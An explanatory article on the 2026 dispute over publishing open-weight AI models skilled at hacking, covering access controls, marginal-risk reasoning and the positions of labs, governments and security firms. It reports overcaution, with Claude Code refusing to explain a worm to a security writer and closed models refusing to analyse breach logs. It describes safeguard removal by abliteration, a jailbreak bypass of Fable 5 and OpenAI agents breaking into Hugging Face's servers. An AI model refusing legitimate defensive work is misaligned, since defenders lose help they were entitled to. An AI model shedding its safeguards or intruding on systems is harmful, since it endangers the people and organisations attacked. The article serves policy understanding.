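# Open-weight AI models and hacking: the dispute over release, refusals and access controls

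## Open and closed models, and the ways access to them is limited

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. By 2026 the best of these models, most of them Chinese, could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and they trailed the strongest commercial systems by months. AI companies, security professionals and governments disagree about whether such models should be released. One side argues that publishing them gives attackers a tool that nobody can take back. The other argues that defenders need them more, and that the filters and vetting around commercial models often obstruct the people who protect computer systems. Companies on both sides have a financial stake in the outcome.

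### What a developer publishes

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, the program processes enormous amounts of text, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly until the outputs improve. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, has about 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

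With a closed model, the developer keeps control of the file of weights and runs the model on computers it controls. Users send requests through a website, or their programs send them through an API (a channel by which one piece of software queries another), and the model's answers are returned the same way. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file on a site such as Hugging Face, and whoever downloads it runs the model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers with high-end graphics chips, without going through Z.ai. A model of this size will not run on a laptop. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the cost of serving and retraining the largest models concentrates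 the risk among well-resourced attackers.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the strict definition requires more than downloadable weights. Under the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition*, developers must also supply the code that produced the weights and information about the training data, though a description is enough for data they cannot share. Most downloadable models do not meet this definition. Bengio and colleagues list several levels of access, from least to most open: a model that outsiders cannot use at all, one they can use through an app, one they can query or even retrain through an API, one with downloadable weights, and one released with its weights, data and code, with or without restrictions on use. For hacking, the release of the weights matters most, because an attacker can run the model without the training data or training code.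 In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) also draw the line between open and closed models at downloadable weights, because releasing them ends the developer's exclusive control.

### How an attack proceeds

The dispute over open-weight models centres on attacks that begin with a flaw in software, though intruders can also get into a network with a stolen password or a convincing email.

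Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, a mistake that lets someone make a program do what it should not. Some go unnoticed for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could use the flaw to crash it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

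An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, a working method of attack, and building one takes several steps. ExploitBench, a public test that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, gives a model a flawed build of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes it. Sixteen markers record how far the model gets, from reproducing a crash, through reading and writing arbitrary memory and taking control of the program's execution, to running arbitrary code. Real attackers are in a similar position whenever a vendor publishes a fix, because the fix shows where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time during which someone knows about a flaw, or can find it, while vulnerable machines still lack the fix.

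To get in, an attacker uses the exploit against a machine they can reach, often starting with only an ordinary user's rights. They may need further flaws to gain more. Anthropic says Mythos Preview chained several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user to complete control.

From there the intruder moves through the network towards whatever is worth stealing or sabotaging. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulation of this stage that AISI built. The simulated corporate network has about 20 machines in four segments, and the attack takes 32 steps from first access to the end. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended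 real one because no staff are watching it and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

### The same request from both sides

Defenders do all of this too. A penetration tester, whom an organisation hires to break into its own systems, goes through every stage above. A maintainer with forty bug reports and time to fix five wants to know which bugs an attacker could use, and a working exploit is better evidence of that than an argument. Someone analysing malware has to ask how it works, as would someone who wanted to copy it.

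The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused to explain how a worm called Shai-Hulud stole login credentials. The worm had been targeting Claude Code's own files. The newsletter's writer had asked which files it searched, how it encoded what it found, and which servers it contacted. Claude Code cited Anthropic's usage policy as the reason for refusing.

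The two askers differ in whether they have permission, which can't be determined from the text of a request. Kapoor and colleagues therefore doubt that a developer who monitors a closed model can reliably tell legitimate searches for vulnerabilities from malicious ones. CAISI had the same difficulty when it tested whether models refuse malicious requests. Because so many hacking tasks serve both attackers and defenders, it had to write 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose outright. GLM-5.2 refused most of those, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that came without a stated malicious purpose. An attacker can also leave out the purpose or make up a legitimate one.

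### The controls, and what publication does to them

The oldest and simplest control is to train a model to refuse certain requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can remove it. One method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples. Another is abliteration, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", an alteration that stops the model refusing anything, good or bad. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can make and post an uncensored model, which people with no particular skill can then download.

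A classifier is a separate, smaller program that screens both requests and answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because it cannot determine users' intentions, the developer has to decide how much harmless work to block along with the harmful. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to catch many requests it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead.

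Vetted access depends on who is asking rather than what they ask. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals apply for one of three access tiers with fewer blocks. They prove their identity, describe their work and attest to their own security measures. By default, Anthropic keeps records of their use to look for abuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Individuals can get only the Defense Access tier, while the Specialized Access tier involves a joint review with the US government. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the program to the identity checks that US law requires of banks.

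Nearly all of these controls depend on the developer standing between the user and the model.

| Control | Where it operates | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | In the weights | Remain in the file, but anyone can train or edit them out |
| Filtering of training data | In the weights | Remains, since nobody can reactivate what the model never learned, though a user can supply the missing information |
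| Classifiers | Around the model | Lost; a developer can publish one with the model, and a downloader can leave it off |
| Account monitoring and bans | Around the model | Lost; a private copy has no account to watch or close |
| Vetted access | At sign-up | Lost for the published model; hosting sites can check downloaders, but copies travel |
| Withdrawal | On the developer's servers | Lost; hosting sites can delete their copies, and others survive |
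| Withholding or delaying release | Before publication | Ends with publication, though defenders keep whatever time they gained |

The two camps hardly dispute this table. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, a company that publishes open-weight models. Their list of lost controls closely matches AISI's. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds limits on the rate of requests and watermarks to the list. A company that also offers its open-weight model as a hosted service can apply every control, but only to the hosted copy.

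Data filtering looks like the exception, and Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable defences. It probably suits biology better than hacking, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove.

### Three things called censorship

People in the dispute use the word "censorship" to mean very different things. In the phrase "uncensored model", it refers to safety refusals. A company decided that its model should not explain how to build a bomb or write ransomware, and someone removed those refusals.

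Political censorship is training that makes a model avoid or slant topics that a government considers sensitive. A familiar example is a Chinese model that will not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Like safety refusals, this behavior is stored in the model's weights, but an edit that removes refusals may not correct slanted answers, because a slanted answer is not a refusal.

Some critics also use the word for company or government limits on who may use or publish a model, though these don't change the model's answers. The broadest example so far is the US order of June 2026, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A commentator writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian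 think tank, argues that government restriction of open models is now a greater danger than the models themselves, because of the harm to innovation and liberty. Someone who holds that view may still want models to refuse requests for ransomware.

### Marginal risk

That criminals could use an open-weight model to hack is no argument against publishing it if they could do the same without it. The concept of marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues worked out for open models in 2024, isolates the harm that a release adds. In symbols, let R(S) be the expected harm from hacking when the set of tools S is in circulation. The marginal risk of publishing a new model m is then

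R(S ∪ {m}) − R(S).

The answer depends heavily on what S includes. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the difference is close to zero. If only closed models match the new one, the difference depends on how well their safeguards hold, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. S should also include existing hacking tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it fails. Human skill belongs in S too, because a model that lets a novice do something new may only make an expert crew faster. m should be the model after a capable attacker has removed its refusals and retrained it for the attack, since testing the version the developer released will understate the danger.

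Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps: name the threat and the attacker, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. In February 2024, they judged that open models added little risk from automated vulnerability-hunting. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with one, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. The two camps now dispute those assumptions.

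Developers of closed models sometimes make the same argument. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had exposed no new capability.

Under this formula, each release joins S and becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the small risks added by ten releases accumulate, however harmless each release looked compared with the one before. Bengio and colleagues raise this as a limit of the approach. The difference can also be negative if R counts what defenders do with the model as well as what attackers do, and advocates of release in effect claim that it is. Kapoor and colleagues do not settle that point, since their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks.

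The capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that does as well on the same tests. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent model without safeguards.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and restricts Mythos Preview to selected partners.
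- **16 April:** Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 with real-time classifiers for hacking requests, as AppSec Santa reports.
- **2 June:** Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extends access to about 150 more organisations.
- **2 June:** The US president issues an executive order on advanced AI and security.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners.
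- **12 June:** The US Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
- **16 June:** Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2.
- **26 June:** The US government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores access to Fable 5.
- **July:** OpenAI agents break into the servers of Hugging Face.
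- **July:** More than 70 companies urge policymakers not to prohibit open weights, as CBS News reports.
- **17 July:** AISI and CAISI publish their tests of GLM-5.2.
- **End of July:** Moonshot's announced date for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.
- **14 August:** Z.ai unveils GLM-5.3; according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it releases the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners.
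- **14 September:** China's cybersecurity standards committee publishes version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Tse and colleagues cite.
- **6 October:** Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers.
- **November:** Concordia AI and Z.ai publish their risk framework for open-weight models.
- **15 December:** Anthropic's deadline for Defense Access members to adopt phishing-resistant logins.

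## The case for holding back models that are good at hacking

Anthropic has made the fullest public case for caution about publishing models that are good at hacking. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the UK's AISI share much of its reasoning. The argument has four premises.

| | Step | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some models can now build working exploits with little human help, and at least one of them is open-weight. | How close open-weight models come to the best closed models at hacking |
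| 2 | Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, monitor their use or correct their faults. | Whether limits on access and release keep the capability from attackers |
| 3 | Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them. | Whether safeguards last once the weights are public |
| 4 | Defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers have such a model. | Whether finding flaws faster helps defenders or attackers more |
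| 5 | So developers should not publish a model at this level until it passes safety tests, or should not publish it at all. | The case for releasing capable models openly; Positions between a ban and unrestricted release |

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could be false, because waiting also has to prevent more harm than it causes. It prevents little if criminals can get the same help from a closed service, and it does a lot of harm if defenders have no other model that will answer their questions. "What refusals and filters cost defenders" covers that harm, and "What attacks with open-weight models have been recorded" compares the feared harm with what attackers have done so far. Political censorship, which also has its own section, is a separate issue. If it makes a Chinese model's code less secure, that is a reason not to build on the model, whether or not the model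 can hack.

### A release that nobody can undo

AISI wrote in July 2026 that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it, but nobody can recall published weights once thousands of people have copied them.

This matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Suppose a release has a probability p of doing net harm, and that the harm would be L. Testing first means a delay, which costs D in lost benefits, and the tests catch a fraction q of the harmful models. Testing first is then worthwhile when

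q × p × L > D.

If a closed model turns out to help attackers, its developer can withdraw it and limit the harm. Once weights are published, the harm can continue for as long as people use the copies, so even a small chance of harm can justify delaying the release.

D is not zero, though, and AISI lists much of what contributes to it. Organisations can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to its developer. They can adapt it to their own work and rely on it staying the same, because the developer cannot change or retire it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is only possible with the weights. AISI describes the problem as balancing these benefits against security and does not ask for a ban.

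### A head start for defenders

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because it expected other developers to match the model and wanted defenders to make use of the time before they did. Writing for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They think that time is now over because "those models have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, which built working exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

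Fasano and colleagues object to the combination of hacking skill and weak safeguards. Simple tricks got GLM-5.3 to help with simulated attacks in most attempts, and they say these tricks failed against safeguarded Claude models. But one of the tricks was abliteration, which outsiders cannot do to Claude because its weights are not public, so part of the difference is simply due to GLM-5.3 being open. The researchers conclude that Z.ai's release significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

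Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, but an attacker could rent the model instead. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes an experiment in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Z.ai can ban users of its own service, but other companies can host the same weights under looser rules.

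Brockman issued a similar warning in *The Defender’s Window* on 17 August 2026, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He wrote that OpenAI had begun limiting its models' hacking capabilities to trusted defenders earlier in the year, that several companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind, and that the next one seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name that model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out that his post links to GLM-5.3. Ten days before Brockman's post, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model.

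Brockman asks defenders to hurry and gives them ten steps, but he does not ask anyone to withhold a model. The steps include giving the security team an AI agent, pointing it first at systems exposed to the internet, using it to sort the backlog of known flaws, and having it write and test the patches. He tried something like this on his own website. A commercially available OpenAI model found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, though he thought many were probably harmless on their own. But the site is simple, and he could approve every change immediately. A hospital running software from dozens of suppliers cannot work like that, so his experience is poor evidence of how long most defenders need.

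Brockman thinks AI may favour defenders in the longer run, because models will write more secure code and prove mathematically that programs are free of certain flaws. If he is right, the danger is greatest while old software is still full of mistakes, and the case for holding models back weakens as people fix those mistakes. Holding a model back also gives a head start only to the defenders who can use it in the meantime. An open letter that OpenAI published in August calls on AI companies to provide access, funding and training, especially to under-resourced defenders of critical infrastructure.

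Brockman's main evidence is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown flaws with leaked login credentials. The incident shows that AI models can break into a real company, but OpenAI was running these agents itself, and the break-in did not require published weights. A programmer who blogs as antirez, and who believes AI may soon be very dangerous, draws the opposite conclusion from it, that the first serious incident will very likely happen inside a leading lab and that open-weight models are the mildest of the risks. But this argument is mainly about accidents, whereas the case for holding models back is mainly about deliberate misuse.

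### Bans, mandatory tests and voluntary delays

Few people in this dispute want to ban open-weight models, though they often accuse each other of it. The accusation became prominent in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). On 24 July, technology companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people concluded that the company wanted a ban.

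Three days later Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thought the reported proposal to stop US companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority, a danger he thinks is the same whether or not the weights are public. To prevent this, he wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

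Amodei accepts that open-weight models potentially carry more risk of hacking and biological attacks than closed ones, for much the same reasons as AISI. He calls for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He adds that the testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part.

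The letter's signatories argued that wide access to capable models strengthens defence. Amodei replied that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". He gave an example from biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. Software vendors, by contrast, can sometimes write a patch in days and send it everywhere at once, even if many owners install it late. Amodei gives no separate argument about hacking and would leave the question to rigorous testing before release. Such tests can measure whether a model builds exploits, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how fast thousands of organisations install patches, which the tests can't measure.

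Some people who share his worries think he underestimates the risks. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences he proposes in an essay fail for open models, because they depend on attackers not having the weights.

Anthropic's requests after testing GLM-5.3 follow the same line as Amodei's statement. As Kumari summarises them, governments should independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and developers should put safeguards around models with advanced hacking skills. Amodei had written that testing should decide whether open models pose an increased risk. Guillaume Princen, the company's head of international, has since said that they carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

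OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

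A testing rule, unlike a ban, allows the release of models that pass. But it may work much like a ban for an open-weight model that is very good at hacking. The developer cannot cite classifiers or account monitoring as safeguards. If the testers also assume that someone will remove the refusals, they will judge only what the model can do, and the developer may have to make it worse at hacking for it to pass. Amodei hopes for a solution and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules.

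David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to this approach and accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But a regulator can keep an unapproved aircraft out of its airspace far more easily than it can keep out a file posted abroad. An outright ban faces the same difficulty, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether any government could implement one.

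Some developers of open-weight models already delay release voluntarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its two-week delay with GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen the safeguards. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. Two weeks gives partners time to examine a model, but it is a very short head start compared with the nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights.

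DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, went further in December 2026 with a policy that, according to Inc. Russia, rates each new model in four areas of risk, including hacking. If a model matches the leading closed systems in any area, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before it publishes the weights. Otherwise it can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some capabilities, and it will decide separately whether to offer the model through its own website and API. A model that leads the open-weight field but trails the leading closed systems needs only an extra risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. Because the levels depend on how a model compares with its competitors rather than on the harm it could do, a model can drop to a lower level as closed models improve, without becoming any safer.

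### The charge of self-interest

Companies that sell access to closed models lose money when customers switch to open weights. Cybernews reports that the European bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. Tom's Hardware mentions Anthropic's interest in a stock market listing alongside the company's warning about GLM-5.3. Lawfare cites an Axios report in which one anonymous source "close to the Trump administration" accused leading AI labs or their allies of lobbying for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Lawfare's account of the accusation names no company.

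In his statement, Amodei concedes that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal, which nobody outside the company can check. Anthropic could also gain from the testing it publicly asks for, because its models might pass thanks to safeguards that an open-weight rival cannot rely on. Brockman recommends OpenAI's products in several of his ten steps, though he adds that competitors' tools would also work.

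Defenders of open weights also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can offer them to customers. All three signed the July letter, and Microsoft led the effort, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and 235 by early August. OpenAI, which earns its money from closed models, was among the later signatories. Its president warned about GLM-5.3 a few weeks afterwards.

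A company's motive is a reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false. Several of these claims can be checked. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat Anthropic's tests. CAISI, which sells no models, published its own assessment twelve days before Anthropic did, and Anthropic says the two broadly agree on what GLM-5.3 can do. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it is not neutral in the competition with China, but AISI is British and reached similar conclusions about the narrowing gap. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Nathan Lambert opposes restrictions, but in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he grants that the worry about hacking is harder to dismiss than the more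 hypothetical fears that followed GPT-4.

Motive matters more for the judgement that delaying release does more good than harm, because testing a model cannot settle that question and a company that sells closed models loses little from waiting. Most of the harm from a delay falls on people who wanted to use the weights, including defenders who cannot get vetted access or cannot send their data to an outside service.

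## The case for releasing capable models openly

Some supporters of open release, including Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argue that it makes computer systems safer because it helps defenders more than attackers. Others give reasons such as national independence or the freedom to own a powerful tool outright, which would still matter if release made hacking somewhat easier. Evidence about attacks can help test the safety argument, but it can't show how much independence or freedom is worth.

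### The July letter

The best-known statement of the case is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories on the day of publication, PPC Land later counted 77, and by 3 August there were more than 270. They include chipmakers, cloud companies and investors, as well as network security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

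Most of the letter is about the US economy. The signatories say that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training its own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. In two paragraphs on security, they argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If everyone depends on a few such models, they say, each is a single point of failure.

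The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". After release the developer loses control of the weights, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. This is close to the second premise of the case for caution, that nobody can undo a release. The signatories reject a ban, which Anthropic says it does not want either. They do not discuss whether models should have to pass safety tests before release, though they warn against "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that would mean waiting for an attack before restricting a model, by which time many people would have copies.

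Some signatories that don't sell chips or cloud hosting also gain from open weights. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Meta's open Llama models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. The letter also defends distillation, which the newspaper says most of the signatories use. OpenAI, which signed the letter, has accused DeepSeek of breaching its terms by distilling its models. The State of AI points out that Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which also signed, are nonprofits with no commercial stake, although corporate members fund much of the Linux Foundation's work. The security firms' signatures are harder to interpret, because these firms know what defenders need but could also build products on free models.

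### Models that defenders can run themselves

Defenders could get comparable capabilities from a closed model if its developer gave them vetted access. The argument for open weights therefore also assumes that some defenders have to run the model on their own machines.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies on 27 July. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia argued that defenders who cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves are held back just when speed matters most. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The company also says the world needs closed models.

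Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), by Delangue and two colleagues, argues that organisations often should not send sensitive data to an outside AI provider. With an open-weight model, a security team can retrain the model on private data and keep everything behind the organisation's own firewall. It can also decide which tools an AI agent may use and which steps need a person's approval. The paper also argues that human oversight means little unless people can see what the agent did and why, which is easier when the surrounding software and its logs are open too. Three months after the paper came out, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the logs of the July break-in because closed models had refused.

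Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* raises two objections. Attackers get the same models, without refusals, and most corporate security teams, unlike Hugging Face, lack the hardware and skill to run them. A team can rent the hardware, as CAISI did, but its data then goes to a cloud company. That may be acceptable if the organisation already keeps its files there, but not if its rules forbid it.

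Smaller models might solve the hardware problem. Hugging Face argues that the system around a model matters a great deal, and that smaller models in systems designed by security experts could match Mythos more cheaply. If so, defenders can do much of their work with models that are already public and have less need for developers to publish the next, most capable one. The argument for private use is therefore strongest for organisations with secret data, skilled staff and problems that smaller models cannot handle.

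### Inspection and repair

The letter's signatories cite the open-source software movement of the 1980s as a precedent. Volunteers and companies wrote programs whose code anyone could read and correct, and much of the internet now runs on them. The signatories think open models can become safer in the same way, as many researchers examine them, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see the vulnerabilities in an open model, but that this also lets people fix them.

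Releasing weights is only partly like releasing source code, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of weights and fix a fault the way a programmer can replace a faulty line. Researchers can still learn a lot from weights by testing a model without limits, measuring what happens inside it and retraining it. A company that wants to know whether a model writes insecure code can check for itself instead of trusting the developer.

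People who run Linux also have a reason to install a security fix, because the flaw endangers them. But a criminal has good reason to keep an old copy of a model after researchers release one that is better at refusing to help with attacks. Inspection therefore does more to protect a model's users than to protect the people someone might attack with it.

### Delangue's argument about compiled programs

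Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Companies usually ship proprietary software only in compiled form, often "stripped" of the names and labels that would help someone understand it. Working out what a stripped program does can take a specialist weeks, so keeping the source secret has given proprietary software some protection.

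Delangue thinks AI has removed most of that protection. Models can increasingly help to read stripped programs, so attackers can search proprietary software for flaws without having its source. Only the vendor can then fix what they find. Attackers can search open-source software too, but many people can share the work of detecting a flaw, confirming it, coordinating a response and distributing the patch. He believes open-source projects usually have more defenders than attackers, closed projects have fewer defenders than attackers, and AI will amplify both imbalances. He wrote on X that closed-source projects would be ten times more at risk than open-source ones, but he did not show how he arrived at that figure.

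FOSS Force (2026) describes a related problem with proprietary software. An organisation may use AI to find a flaw in a product it depends on but have no way to fix it. The article's author helped create OpenELA, a group that works to keep the source code of business versions of Linux available.

It is unclear how far AI has removed the protection. Quarkslab, a security company, tested this after a customer claimed that AI had made obfuscation (deliberately scrambling a program to make it hard to understand) pointless. It asked AI agents to recover hidden text from increasingly well-protected programs, and concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either". Software that runs only on a vendor's servers is also harder to study, because attackers have no copy to take apart.

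Vendors have another advantage that Delangue's comparison leaves out. They can run AI on their own source code, while outside attackers have to start from the compiled version. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, because attackers can read the source too. Many of these projects also depend on one or two unpaid maintainers, who may not be able to handle a large number of AI-generated bug reports.

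Publishing a capable model may not reduce attacks overall, even if open-source software gains more than proprietary software. Open-weight models help with the repair work if maintainers can't afford closed ones or can't get them to answer security questions. But the world cannot replace its proprietary software within a few months. Delangue himself points out that most old firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, is closed and no longer maintained. A public model that reads compiled programs would help attackers find flaws in those devices, and often nobody would be left to write a patch.

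### Who decides who may defend themselves

When access to the best models is limited, the companies that own them and the governments that regulate those companies decide who can use them for defence. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an MIT Technology Review article (Newsroom America, 2026).

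The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies this worry to the US restrictions of that summer. Export controls and pre-release reviews can reduce risk, but a government can also use them to punish companies that displease it. The June order against Anthropic came after a public clash over military use of its models, which made people suspicious of the government's motives. The article accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It mainly objects that limits on access draw money and attention away from patching and stronger infrastructure. They do so while the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of CISA, the federal agency that helps protect critical systems.

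Outside the United States, the worry is about dependence on American models. In April 2026, India was seeking access to Mythos for its critical infrastructure. Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, called the request misguided. He argued that if India's essential services relied on such a model, a change in US foreign policy could take away their defences. The June order, about six weeks later, cut off every user from Fable 5 for 19 days, an interruption that would not have affected an organisation running a model on its own servers.

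Prakash, who discloses that his views may conflict with those of his clients, also argues that defenders don't need the best model. Most successful attacks use known flaws that nobody has patched, so he considers low cost and the ability to modify a model more important. This weakens the case for asking Washington for access to Mythos. But it also means India would lose less if developers delayed their most capable open-weight models, provided the cheaper ones stayed available.

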